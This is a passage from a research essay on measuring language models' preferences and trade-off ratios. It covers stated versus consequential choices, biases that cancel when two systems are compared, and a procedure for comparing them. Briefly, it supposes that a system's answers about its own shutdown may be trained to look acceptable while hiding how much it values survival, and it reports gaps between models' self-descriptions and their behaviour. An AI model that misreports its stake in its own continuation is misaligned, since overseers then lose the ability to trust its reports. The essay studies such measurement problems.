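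The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, a model produced one version for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better without knowing which outcomes had been promised.

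Across 8,400 such pairs, the version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Neither a larger gap in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays increased the win rate.

The judges could detect better work, and the models could produce it:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version |
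|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make a great effort, or not | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class", or only "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Even the top of the interval for preferred outcomes, 53.6%, corresponds to only about an eighth of the effect of urging more effort, measured on the logit scale. The models wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful, so they didn't simply ignore the promised consequences.

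Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences from paired choices do not act as incentives, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore "not necessarily a safety concern". The first conclusion is well supported for these models and tasks. The second needs more care, because an AI system can act on a preference without working harder for it. For example, allocating medical aid is much more like making the original paired choices than like entering an essay competition. Zhou and Ackerman also describe an experiment by Slama and co-authors (2026) in which preferences predicted models' donation advice, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

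Quality of work may also be a poor measure of a model's preferences. Developers train models to do good work regardless of its purpose, and a conscientious human translator does good work even for a charity she dislikes. Zhou and Ackerman did not run the experiment on people, so we don't know how large an effect to expect.

The experiment provides no evidence for or against the trade-off ratios. If neither saving 1,000 lives nor saving 10 lives affects the quality of a model's essays, the essays can't show how the model trades one against the other.

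### Letting models answer "equal" or "depends"

Most of these studies use forced choices, which produce an answer even if the model has no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* measures how much this matters for 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The models compared the values in the abstract, two at a time, and then chose between actions in 3,000 described dilemmas. The researchers made one ranking of the values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two.

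They did this under three sets of rules:

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Higher (for Llama 3.1 405B, up from about 0.2 to 0.7) |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

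When the rules allowed it, models answered "equal" or "depends" to between 48 and 100% of the abstract questions, and the researchers left these answers out of the rankings. This probably explains the improvement in the second row, because a forced choice between two values that a model weights equally depends on something trivial, such as their order. The remaining comparisons are those on which the model has a clear preference.

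The correlation in the third row, which drops sharply, is unreliable because it's based on so little data, as the researchers point out. Many models gave a neutral answer in most of the dilemmas too, so there were few definite choices from which to build a ranking. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models' preferences contradict their choices.

The same model can appear consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the researcher permits. If a study reports a single correlation between what models say and what they choose, that correlation might have been different with other answer options.

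Discarding neutral answers helps with rankings but would be a mistake when estimating trade-off ratios. If a model is indifferent between a room with a harbour view and an otherwise identical room without one that costs $40 less, the view is worth $40 to it, so "equal" is the most informative answer it can give. A researcher could keep these answers by assuming that a model answers "equal" when the difference in utility is below some threshold, and estimating that threshold along with the coefficients.

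An answer of "depends", by contrast, may mean that the question leaves out something important. In that case, the model has no single trade-off ratio to find, and a forced choice would hide this by producing one anyway.

### "Revealed" choices that are still hypothetical

Like *Mind the Gap*, several other studies use the word "revealed" for choices in an imagined situation. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 questions about general principles and paired each with several concrete scenarios. For the two models they report on in detail, the probability of following a given principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 0.37 (GPT-4.1) and 0.36 (Gemini 2.0 Flash).

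One general question was whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the scenarios, a self-driving car could swerve away from five pedestrians and hit one or two other people instead. Wang and colleagues object that the model faced no actual choice in either the general question or the scenarios, so comparing them doesn't test revealed preferences.

A second problem is that different answers can be consistent. Someone can accept one death to save five but reject two. A researcher who wanted to measure the trade-off ratio would vary the number of victims to find the point at which the model stops swerving. Gu and colleagues treat such a switch as a sign that the model has changed its guiding principle, but the model may have applied the same trade-off throughout.

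In some of their pairs, the general question and the scenario are also about different things. One general question was whether *people* put physical attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model had to imagine being a man called Peter and choose between an average-looking woman who earns $90,000 and a very attractive one who earns $70,000. The general question asks for a belief about human behaviour, so a model can answer it correctly whatever it would choose as Peter.

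Bo, Mok and Anderson, in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found that language models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but favoured the algorithms when betting. In data from mid-2024, eight models rated their trust in human experts and algorithms on 27 tasks, from 1 to 100. Every model rated the humans higher, by 5 to 31 points on average. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time, though it was the better predictor in only half the trials.

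The $100 existed only in the prompt. The bet also included the predictors' track records, which the trust question did not, so the reversal could reflect how models use evidence about accuracy rather than a difference between what they say and what they do. One predictor's accuracy was always 90% and the other's was always 50%. Varying these accuracies more finely would let the design measure a trade-off ratio, which is how many percentage points of accuracy a model would give up to have an algorithm instead of a human.

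### Stated and inferred costs in medical decisions

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing ratios, using medical diagnosis. It tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning on descriptions of patients in four areas, including heart disease and fever in children. For each patient, a model stated the probability of illness and, separately, diagnosed illness, diagnosed no illness or deferred the decision.

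The researchers assumed that each model tries to keep its expected cost low, with one cost for a false alarm, another for a missed illness and a third for deferring. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are

diagnose illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

diagnose no illness: p × cost of a missed illness

defer: cost of deferring

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The model should then diagnose illness if the probability of illness is above 50%, diagnose no illness if it is below 12.5%, and defer in between. We can therefore infer the relative penalties from the probabilities at which the model's decisions change. Yamin and colleagues estimated them with a logit model and reported only ratios, such as the penalty for a missed illness divided by that for a false alarm.

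The researchers also asked each model directly what costs it would use, both in general and for particular patients. All the models struggled to describe the costs that best explained their own decisions and to adopt different costs when instructed to.

If a model's stated ratio makes a missed illness 10 times as bad as a false alarm, and the model cannot defer, it should diagnose illness whenever the probability of illness exceeds 9%. If it does so only above 33%, its decisions imply that a missed illness is only twice as bad. A hospital that relied on the stated ratio would then miss far more cases than it expected.

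The inferred ratio is correct only if the model acts on the probabilities it states. If a model starts diagnosing illness at a stated probability of 20%, the implied ratio is 4. But if its decisions in those cases are based on a probability of 10%, the ratio is 9. The earlier paper by Yamin and colleagues tested this assumption. If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient, adding the model's decision should not improve predictions of whether the patient is ill. Adding it did improve predictions, so the stated probabilities left out some of the models' information, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. In the later study, the results did not change significantly when the researchers asked for probabilities in other ways or added noise to them.

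This comparison of ratios is hypothetical on both sides, since no patient received treatment and the model had nothing at stake. The equivalent for people would be to ask shoppers directly how much more they would pay for a tender steak, then compare their answers with the results of an ordinary choice experiment. People can be bad at describing their own trade-offs and still make the same trade-offs in a survey as in a shop. The same could be true of models, so the poor self-descriptions are a reason not to ask a model for its ratios, but they don't count against inferring the ratios from hypothetical choices.

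### The comparison nobody has made

The studies differ in what followed from the models' choices and in whether they compared rankings or ratios:

| Study | What followed from the choice | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The model did the task | Rankings, between models |
| Abels and colleagues | Tokens in a game | Preference weights, which give ratios, between survey and games |
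| Zhou and Ackerman | A promised outcome | Utilities with quality of work |
| *Mind the Gap* | Nothing | Rankings, between abstract questions and dilemmas |
| Gu and colleagues | Nothing | Probabilities of following a principle |
| Bo and colleagues | An imaginary bet | Direction of preference |
| Yamin and colleagues | Nothing | Ratios, between self-description and decisions |

None of these studies gives a model the same choices with and without consequences and tests whether the coefficients differ only by a common scale factor. Economists ran that test on choices about salmon and tea, and the case for trusting human trade-off ratios rests on it.

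Wang and colleagues' tasks would suit such an experiment. A researcher could offer a model a choice between 20 temperature conversions and 5 metaphors, and vary both numbers across questions. In half the prompts, she would tell the model that it must do the work it chooses, and in the other half that it will do neither task. She would fit a choice model to each half, with separate constants for position bias, and apply the Swait–Louviere test to the shared coefficients. The trade-off ratio would be the number of conversions the model is willing to do in place of one metaphor.

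Matching ratios would not be enough. A model whose answers didn't depend on whether it had to do the work would also produce perfectly matching ratios. To test whether the consequences affect the model's choices, the researcher should also let it choose neither task. If the model turned down work more often when it had to do the task it chose, but still traded conversions for metaphors at the same rate, the result would match what Lusk and Schroeder found in people buying steak.

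## Comparing two AI systems: which biases cancel

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers comparing the priorities of AI systems have to rely mostly on hypothetical answers. These may still be informative, because a comparison between two systems can be right even when the trade-off ratios measured within each are wrong.

### Three kinds of bias

Suppose a researcher measures how much each of two systems values two goods, X and Y. By a good's true value we will mean the value she would have inferred from choices with consequences. Three kinds of bias can separate her measurements from the true values:

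- *System-wide bias* multiplies all of one system's values by the same factor. For example, a system that gives money half its proper weight doubles every value in dollars.
- *Shared bias* multiplies the value of one good by the same factor in every system, as an especially tempting description might.
- *Idiosyncratic bias* changes the value of one good in one system only.

Scale correction removes neither shared nor idiosyncratic bias, because both are attribute-specific. Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add up:

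log M(s,g) = log V(s,g) + a(s) + b(g) + c(s,g)

Here M is the measured value of good g in system s, V is its true value, and a, b and c are the logarithms of the system-wide, shared and idiosyncratic factors.

Subtracting the equation for Y from the equation for X within one system removes a(s), which is the same for both goods. The result is the logarithm of that system's trade-off ratio, which still contains the shared bias. Subtracting system 2's result from system 1's then removes b(X) and b(Y), which are the same in both systems. This leaves

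log(measured double ratio) = log(true double ratio) + [c(1,X) − c(1,Y)] − [c(2,X) − c(2,Y)]

where the double ratio is system 1's ratio of X to Y divided by system 2's. No further subtraction removes the idiosyncratic terms, which cancel only by luck.

In the following example, each row of the table adds one more bias to the row above.

| | System 1: X, Y | Ratio | System 2: X, Y | Ratio | Double ratio |
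|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 4, 2 | 2 | 3, 3 | 1 | 2 |
| System 1 inflated 5 times, system 2 twice | 20, 10 | 2 | 6, 6 | 1 | 2 |
| X halved in both systems | 10, 10 | 1 | 3, 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| X cut to a quarter in system 1 only | 2.5, 10 | 0.25 | 3, 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the third row, system 1 seems indifferent between the goods and system 2 seems to prefer Y. In fact, system 1 prefers X and system 2 is indifferent. But the researcher can still correctly conclude that system 1 values X, relative to Y, twice as much as system 2 does. In the last row, training has lowered the value of X only in system 1's answers, so she would wrongly conclude that system 2 values X more, relative to Y.

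An idiosyncratic bias reverses a comparison only if the bias is larger than the true difference. If the true double ratio had been 10, cutting X to a quarter would have reduced it to 2.5, and the direction would still be right. Large differences between systems are therefore safer to report than small ones.

In the hotel-room study, shortening the description of club access produced a shared bias, because it lowered the value of access by a similar proportion for all three language models. The bias from praising the harbour view was only partly shared, because the praise raised the view's value much less for Gemini than for the other two models. This changes any comparison with Gemini by a factor of about two or more.

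The algebra covers only biases that multiply a value. An opt-in constant or a pull towards the first option adds to a value, so the researcher has to remove it before taking ratios. She should also use marginal values or coefficients, not totals. If a system dislikes a good, the good's value is negative, so she cannot take its logarithm.

### Training as attribute-specific bias

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further to follow instructions and give acceptable answers. This further training could cause any of the three biases. Training that only makes a system's choices more consistent changes the scale of its raw coefficients, which is a system-wide bias. If all developers discourage the same answers equally strongly, the bias is shared. A developer can also train answers to particular questions in its own way, which can create a bias specific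 to that system and those questions.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) found signs that training affects some attributes much more than others. The study compared eleven language models with people in four surveys in which respondents rated descriptions of people whose characteristics varied independently. One survey asked how close respondents could imagine being to someone from another country, on a scale from "should not come to Germany" to "family member".

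Human respondents gave lower ratings to unemployed people, people who spoke no German, and Muslims. Most of the models also rated the first two groups lower. But some models reversed the human pattern on nationality and religion, rating Syrians above Poles or Ukrainians and Muslims above non-religious people. A difference in scale can't explain these reversals, because it changes the size of effects but not their direction.

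Human answers are not the correct answers for a language model, so disagreeing with them isn't a bias in itself. The models' negative biases towards marginalized groups persisted in less explicit tests, which is more telling. Ratings were most favourable in models trained to follow instructions, and for characteristics that researchers commonly test, such as gender and race. Weeber and colleagues suspect that mentioning a group triggers answers learned in training. They cite an earlier study in which models showed little prejudice when the prompt named a person's race, but a good deal when the person wrote in African American English.

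This is a problem for choice experiments, which name every attribute. It may also affect groups unequally. In another study that Weeber and colleagues cite, instruction-trained models favoured female and Black job applicants but disadvantaged applicants with disabilities.

The same could happen with questions about an AI system's own shutdown or moral status, which these surveys did not cover. One developer might train its system to answer that it doesn't mind being shut down, while another does not train its system on such answers. The measured value of survival would then fall only in the first system. That system would be giving the answer that looks best, as people did when they overstated what fair-trade tea was worth to them.

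But some effects of training are real changes in a system's priorities, not biases. Buchanan and Foster were able to set a small model's attitude to risk by training it further. If a developer did this to one of two systems, and the new attitude also governed the investments that system made, the two would have different priorities and a comparison should show the difference. Training causes bias only to the extent that it changes hypothetical answers and consequential choices by different amounts.

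#### Do stated differences between models match their behaviour?

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether models that describe themselves differently also behave differently. The 25 models rated how well statements about typical chatbot behaviour, such as refusing ambiguous requests, described them. They also responded to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of these responses.

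Across five traits, the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was only 0.09. For caution it was −0.14, although human raters and AI judges agreed fairly well about which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Changing the question format alone also produced an unrelated ordering of the models.

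Contreras suggests that training shapes how models describe themselves without making their behaviour match. If so, comparing models by their self-descriptions is close to useless for most of these traits. Trade-off ratios might do better, because they could cancel the system-wide bias that remained when the models rated themselves on one trait at a time, and because they can be drawn from choices instead of ratings.

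#### When the direction of the bias is known

A researcher who can guess which way training pushes the answers may still be able to draw a conclusion when the difference between the systems runs the opposite way. Suppose system 1's developer trained it to play down its own survival, and system 2's developer did not. If system 1 still gives survival more weight than system 2 does, relative to some other good, the true difference is probably even larger. If system 1 gives it less weight, the researcher has learned almost nothing, because the training alone could have caused that result.

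### Are the biases shared?

There is a reasonable case that two AI systems often have similar biases, because developers train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods.

The best evidence for this comes from Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026). *Knowing But Not Doing* measured how ten models from American and Chinese developers prioritize ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power. The models filled in a standard questionnaire and answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in situations taken from Reddit. Each question had four options, and each option expressed a different value. Both the questionnaire and the multiple-choice questions were hypothetical.

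The models' choices in the Reddit situations were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair. Their questionnaire answers were also similar, with correlations above 0.85 for all pairs that did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a model's questionnaire answers matched its own choices poorly, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people. Since the models largely agreed with one another on both measures, most of the gap between their answers and their choices must be common to all of them, and a shared gap cancels when two models are compared.

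Gemini's questionnaire answers, however, correlated at only 0.70 on average with those of the other models, although its choices matched theirs almost perfectly. From the questionnaire alone, a researcher would have concluded that Gemini had unusual priorities, but its choices showed no sign of them.

The near-perfect agreement in choices is also less impressive than it sounds. The human participants' average choices correlated with the models' at 0.99 too, so the agreement may reflect that some options were better advice than others. Two models could also reach 0.99 if one picked the options for some unpopular value twice as often as the other.

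Agreement was lower when choices had consequences. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed only moderately about which work tasks they preferred, although position bias may explain part of this. They also gave 20 models free time. When the models could only write, they wrote similar essays, and an AI system labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative". When the models also had a computer and web search, they did different things. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualizations, while GPT-5.4 tended to read astronomy news. Similar writing is therefore weak evidence of similar behaviour.

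For work tasks, models agreed more with others of similar capability. This suggests comparing such models, which may also share more biases. But even models from one developer can answer differently. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that later and larger Qwen models gave answers that clustered more tightly and were farther from people's answers than those of earlier, smaller ones. This shift would affect any comparison of an old version with a new one, whether the models' priorities changed or only their answers.

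The main argument against shared bias is that developers have different reasons to train specific answers. A company embarrassed by a published exchange rate between nationalities could train its next model to answer that question differently without changing its other answers. Grok 4 Fast valued racial groups roughly equally, while most other models did not. We can't determine from the exchange rates whether it had different priorities or its developer trained it differently on questions about race.

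It is therefore reasonable to assume that two AI systems share a bias about hotel rooms or office tasks, since few developers have reason to treat these subjects specially. The assumption is poor for shutdown, moral status and protected groups, the subjects on which people most want to compare systems.

### Older methods for comparing groups

Sociologists and political scientists have long had to compare groups that answer questions differently. Psychologists call the condition for doing this *measurement invariance*: a question must measure the same thing in each group. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI systems, calls it necessary for any valid comparison between populations. A weaker version allows groups to differ in how high their answers generally are and how noisy they are, but requires each question to be as strongly related to the trait it measures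 in one group as in another.

#### Unequal noise

*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) shows how unequal noise can create an apparent difference between groups, using data on the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women. The difference was statistically significant and suggested that universities rewarded men more for publishing.

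But the women's coefficients were smaller for every variable, not just for articles. Women's careers in that period may have varied more in ways the data did not record, which would make their promotions less predictable and shrink all their coefficients. When Allison allowed the amount of noise to differ between men and women, as the Swait–Louviere test does for surveys and real choices, the remaining differences were no longer significant (p = 0.13).

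Allison points out that a researcher has to assume at least one coefficient is the same in both groups to find out which others differ, and that there is no foolproof way to use the data to choose that coefficient.

This choice can reverse the conclusion. In Allison's estimates, articles counted about 1.9 times as much for men as for women relative to the effect of department prestige. Relative to the effect of undergraduate college selectivity, they counted only about half as much for men as for women, although the women's coefficient for selectivity is very imprecise. Likewise, a double ratio for two AI systems can show that system 1 values X more relative to Y than system 2 does, but not whether the systems differ about X or about Y.

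Allison recommended using the method routinely. Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argues against this because the method, as originally proposed, can have serious problems.

#### Anchoring vignettes

Another approach is to measure how each respondent uses the answer scale by asking about something they should all judge alike. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, did this with *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, then asked the same question about imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. One was Alison, whose neighbours were backing an opposition candidate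 likely to win. Another was Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence.

The Chinese respondents claimed to have more say than the Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out of office and China had no comparable elections. But 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses. When King and colleagues compared people's answers with their ratings of the vignettes, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

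In the simplest version of the method, a respondent's corrected position is

(own rating − Moses's rating) / (Alison's rating − Moses's rating)

Suppose one respondent rates Moses 1, Alison 3 and herself 2, and another rates Moses 3, Alison 5 and himself 4. Both have a corrected position of 0.5, even though his self-rating is twice hers. Subtraction removes the effect of a tendency to give high ratings, and division removes the effect of a tendency to spread ratings widely.

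The method assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the imaginary people, and that all respondents understand each vignette in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* found violations of both assumptions in eight countries in Africa and Asia, while earlier evidence from Europe and the United States was mixed. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* attributes such failures partly to the effort of imagining a stranger from a written description.

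A researcher could ask each of two AI systems how much it would mind being shut down, and how much two fictional AI systems in different situations would mind. Comparing the answers would correct for a system's tendency to give high ratings to everything. But a developer may well have trained its system to speak carefully about itself and not about fictional characters. The system would then use the scale differently for itself than for the fictional systems, and the correction would not remove the effect of that training.

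### A procedure

A researcher comparing two systems could proceed as follows.

1. Give both systems the same choices in the same format, with attributes that vary independently, and let either both or neither reason before answering.
2. Ask every question with the options in both orders, and estimate position bias separately for each system.
3. Repeat the questions in several wordings, written before seeing any results. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 wordings per question and found that answers sometimes depended on whether "God" had a capital letter or "organisation" was spelled with a "z". Choices may suffer less than ratings. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, scores varied by 9.3% across wordings for the questionnaire but by only 2.5% for the choices.
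4. Within each system, test whether the coefficients from different wordings are proportional. If they are not, the system has no single set of trade-off ratios to compare.
5. Run the same test between the two systems. If it finds no difference, stop there, because picking out individual goods afterwards invites false positives. With ten goods there are 45 pairs, and about two would differ significantly by chance alone.
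6. Calculate the double ratios, with intervals.
7. Repeat some of the choices with real consequences.

As with human respondents, a passed test is weak evidence if one system chooses almost at random. Davis and colleagues found that the risk of misreading the result depends more on how precisely the scale is estimated than on how large it is, so researchers should report the uncertainty of each system's relative scale.

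Double ratios need a lot of data because they combine the errors of four estimates. If each value has a standard error of 15% and the errors are independent, the interval around a double ratio of 2 runs from about 1.1 to 3.6. With standard errors of 20%, it runs from about 0.9 to 4.4, which includes 1, so the two systems' trade-off ratios could be equal. The interval will also be too narrow unless it reflects variation between wordings, for instance by resampling the wordings along with the questions.

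#### Consequential choices as an anchor

A researcher can test whether the bias cancels by making both systems do the work they choose. Suppose that in hypothetical choices, system 1 would do eight temperature conversions in place of writing one metaphor and system 2 would do four, so the double ratio is 2. If the numbers fall to six and three when the choices have consequences, the double ratio is still 2, which means that the hypothetical answers were biased by the same factor in both systems. If both numbers are now four, the double ratio falls to 1, and the apparent difference between the systems was entirely idiosyncratic bias.

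If several such checks find idiosyncratic biases no larger than, say, a factor of 1.3, a hypothetical double ratio of 4 for a similar trade-off is probably real, while one of 1.2 may well not be. But it is hard to attach real consequences to choices about human lives or a system's own shutdown. Most anchors will therefore come from everyday trade-offs, which are poor evidence about subjects where developers train specific answers.

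#### What to report

The researcher should decide in advance how much she will report in each case:

| Finding | Report |
|---|---|
| Size and direction hold across orders, wordings and anchors, and the interval excludes 1 | The double ratio and its interval |
| Direction holds but size varies | Only which system gives X more weight relative to Y |
| Direction changes, or one system's choices are nearly random | Nothing |
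| Developers probably trained specific answers, and no anchor exists | Nothing, unless the likely bias works against the finding |

Having no result to report is different from finding that two systems are alike. *STONIC* (2026) makes a similar distinction when testing whether models' ratings of separate options predict their later choices between them. Ten model configurations passed every check, seven failed at least one, and another 18 lacked usable data. The study does not count those 18 as lacking consistency.

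In the hotel room example, the rule would exclude any claim about whether Llama or GPT-4o gives the view more weight, because the answer depended on which room came first. It might allow a claim about Llama and Gemini. Llama's ratio of club access to free cancellation was about 60 to 70% of Gemini's in both orders, and about a third of Gemini's when the user was a business traveller. Llama's ratio was lower each time, but by varying amounts, so a researcher could report only that Llama gives club access less weight relative to free cancellation than Gemini does, provided that this also holds across wordings. She would also have to say that nobody has checked this against real bookings.
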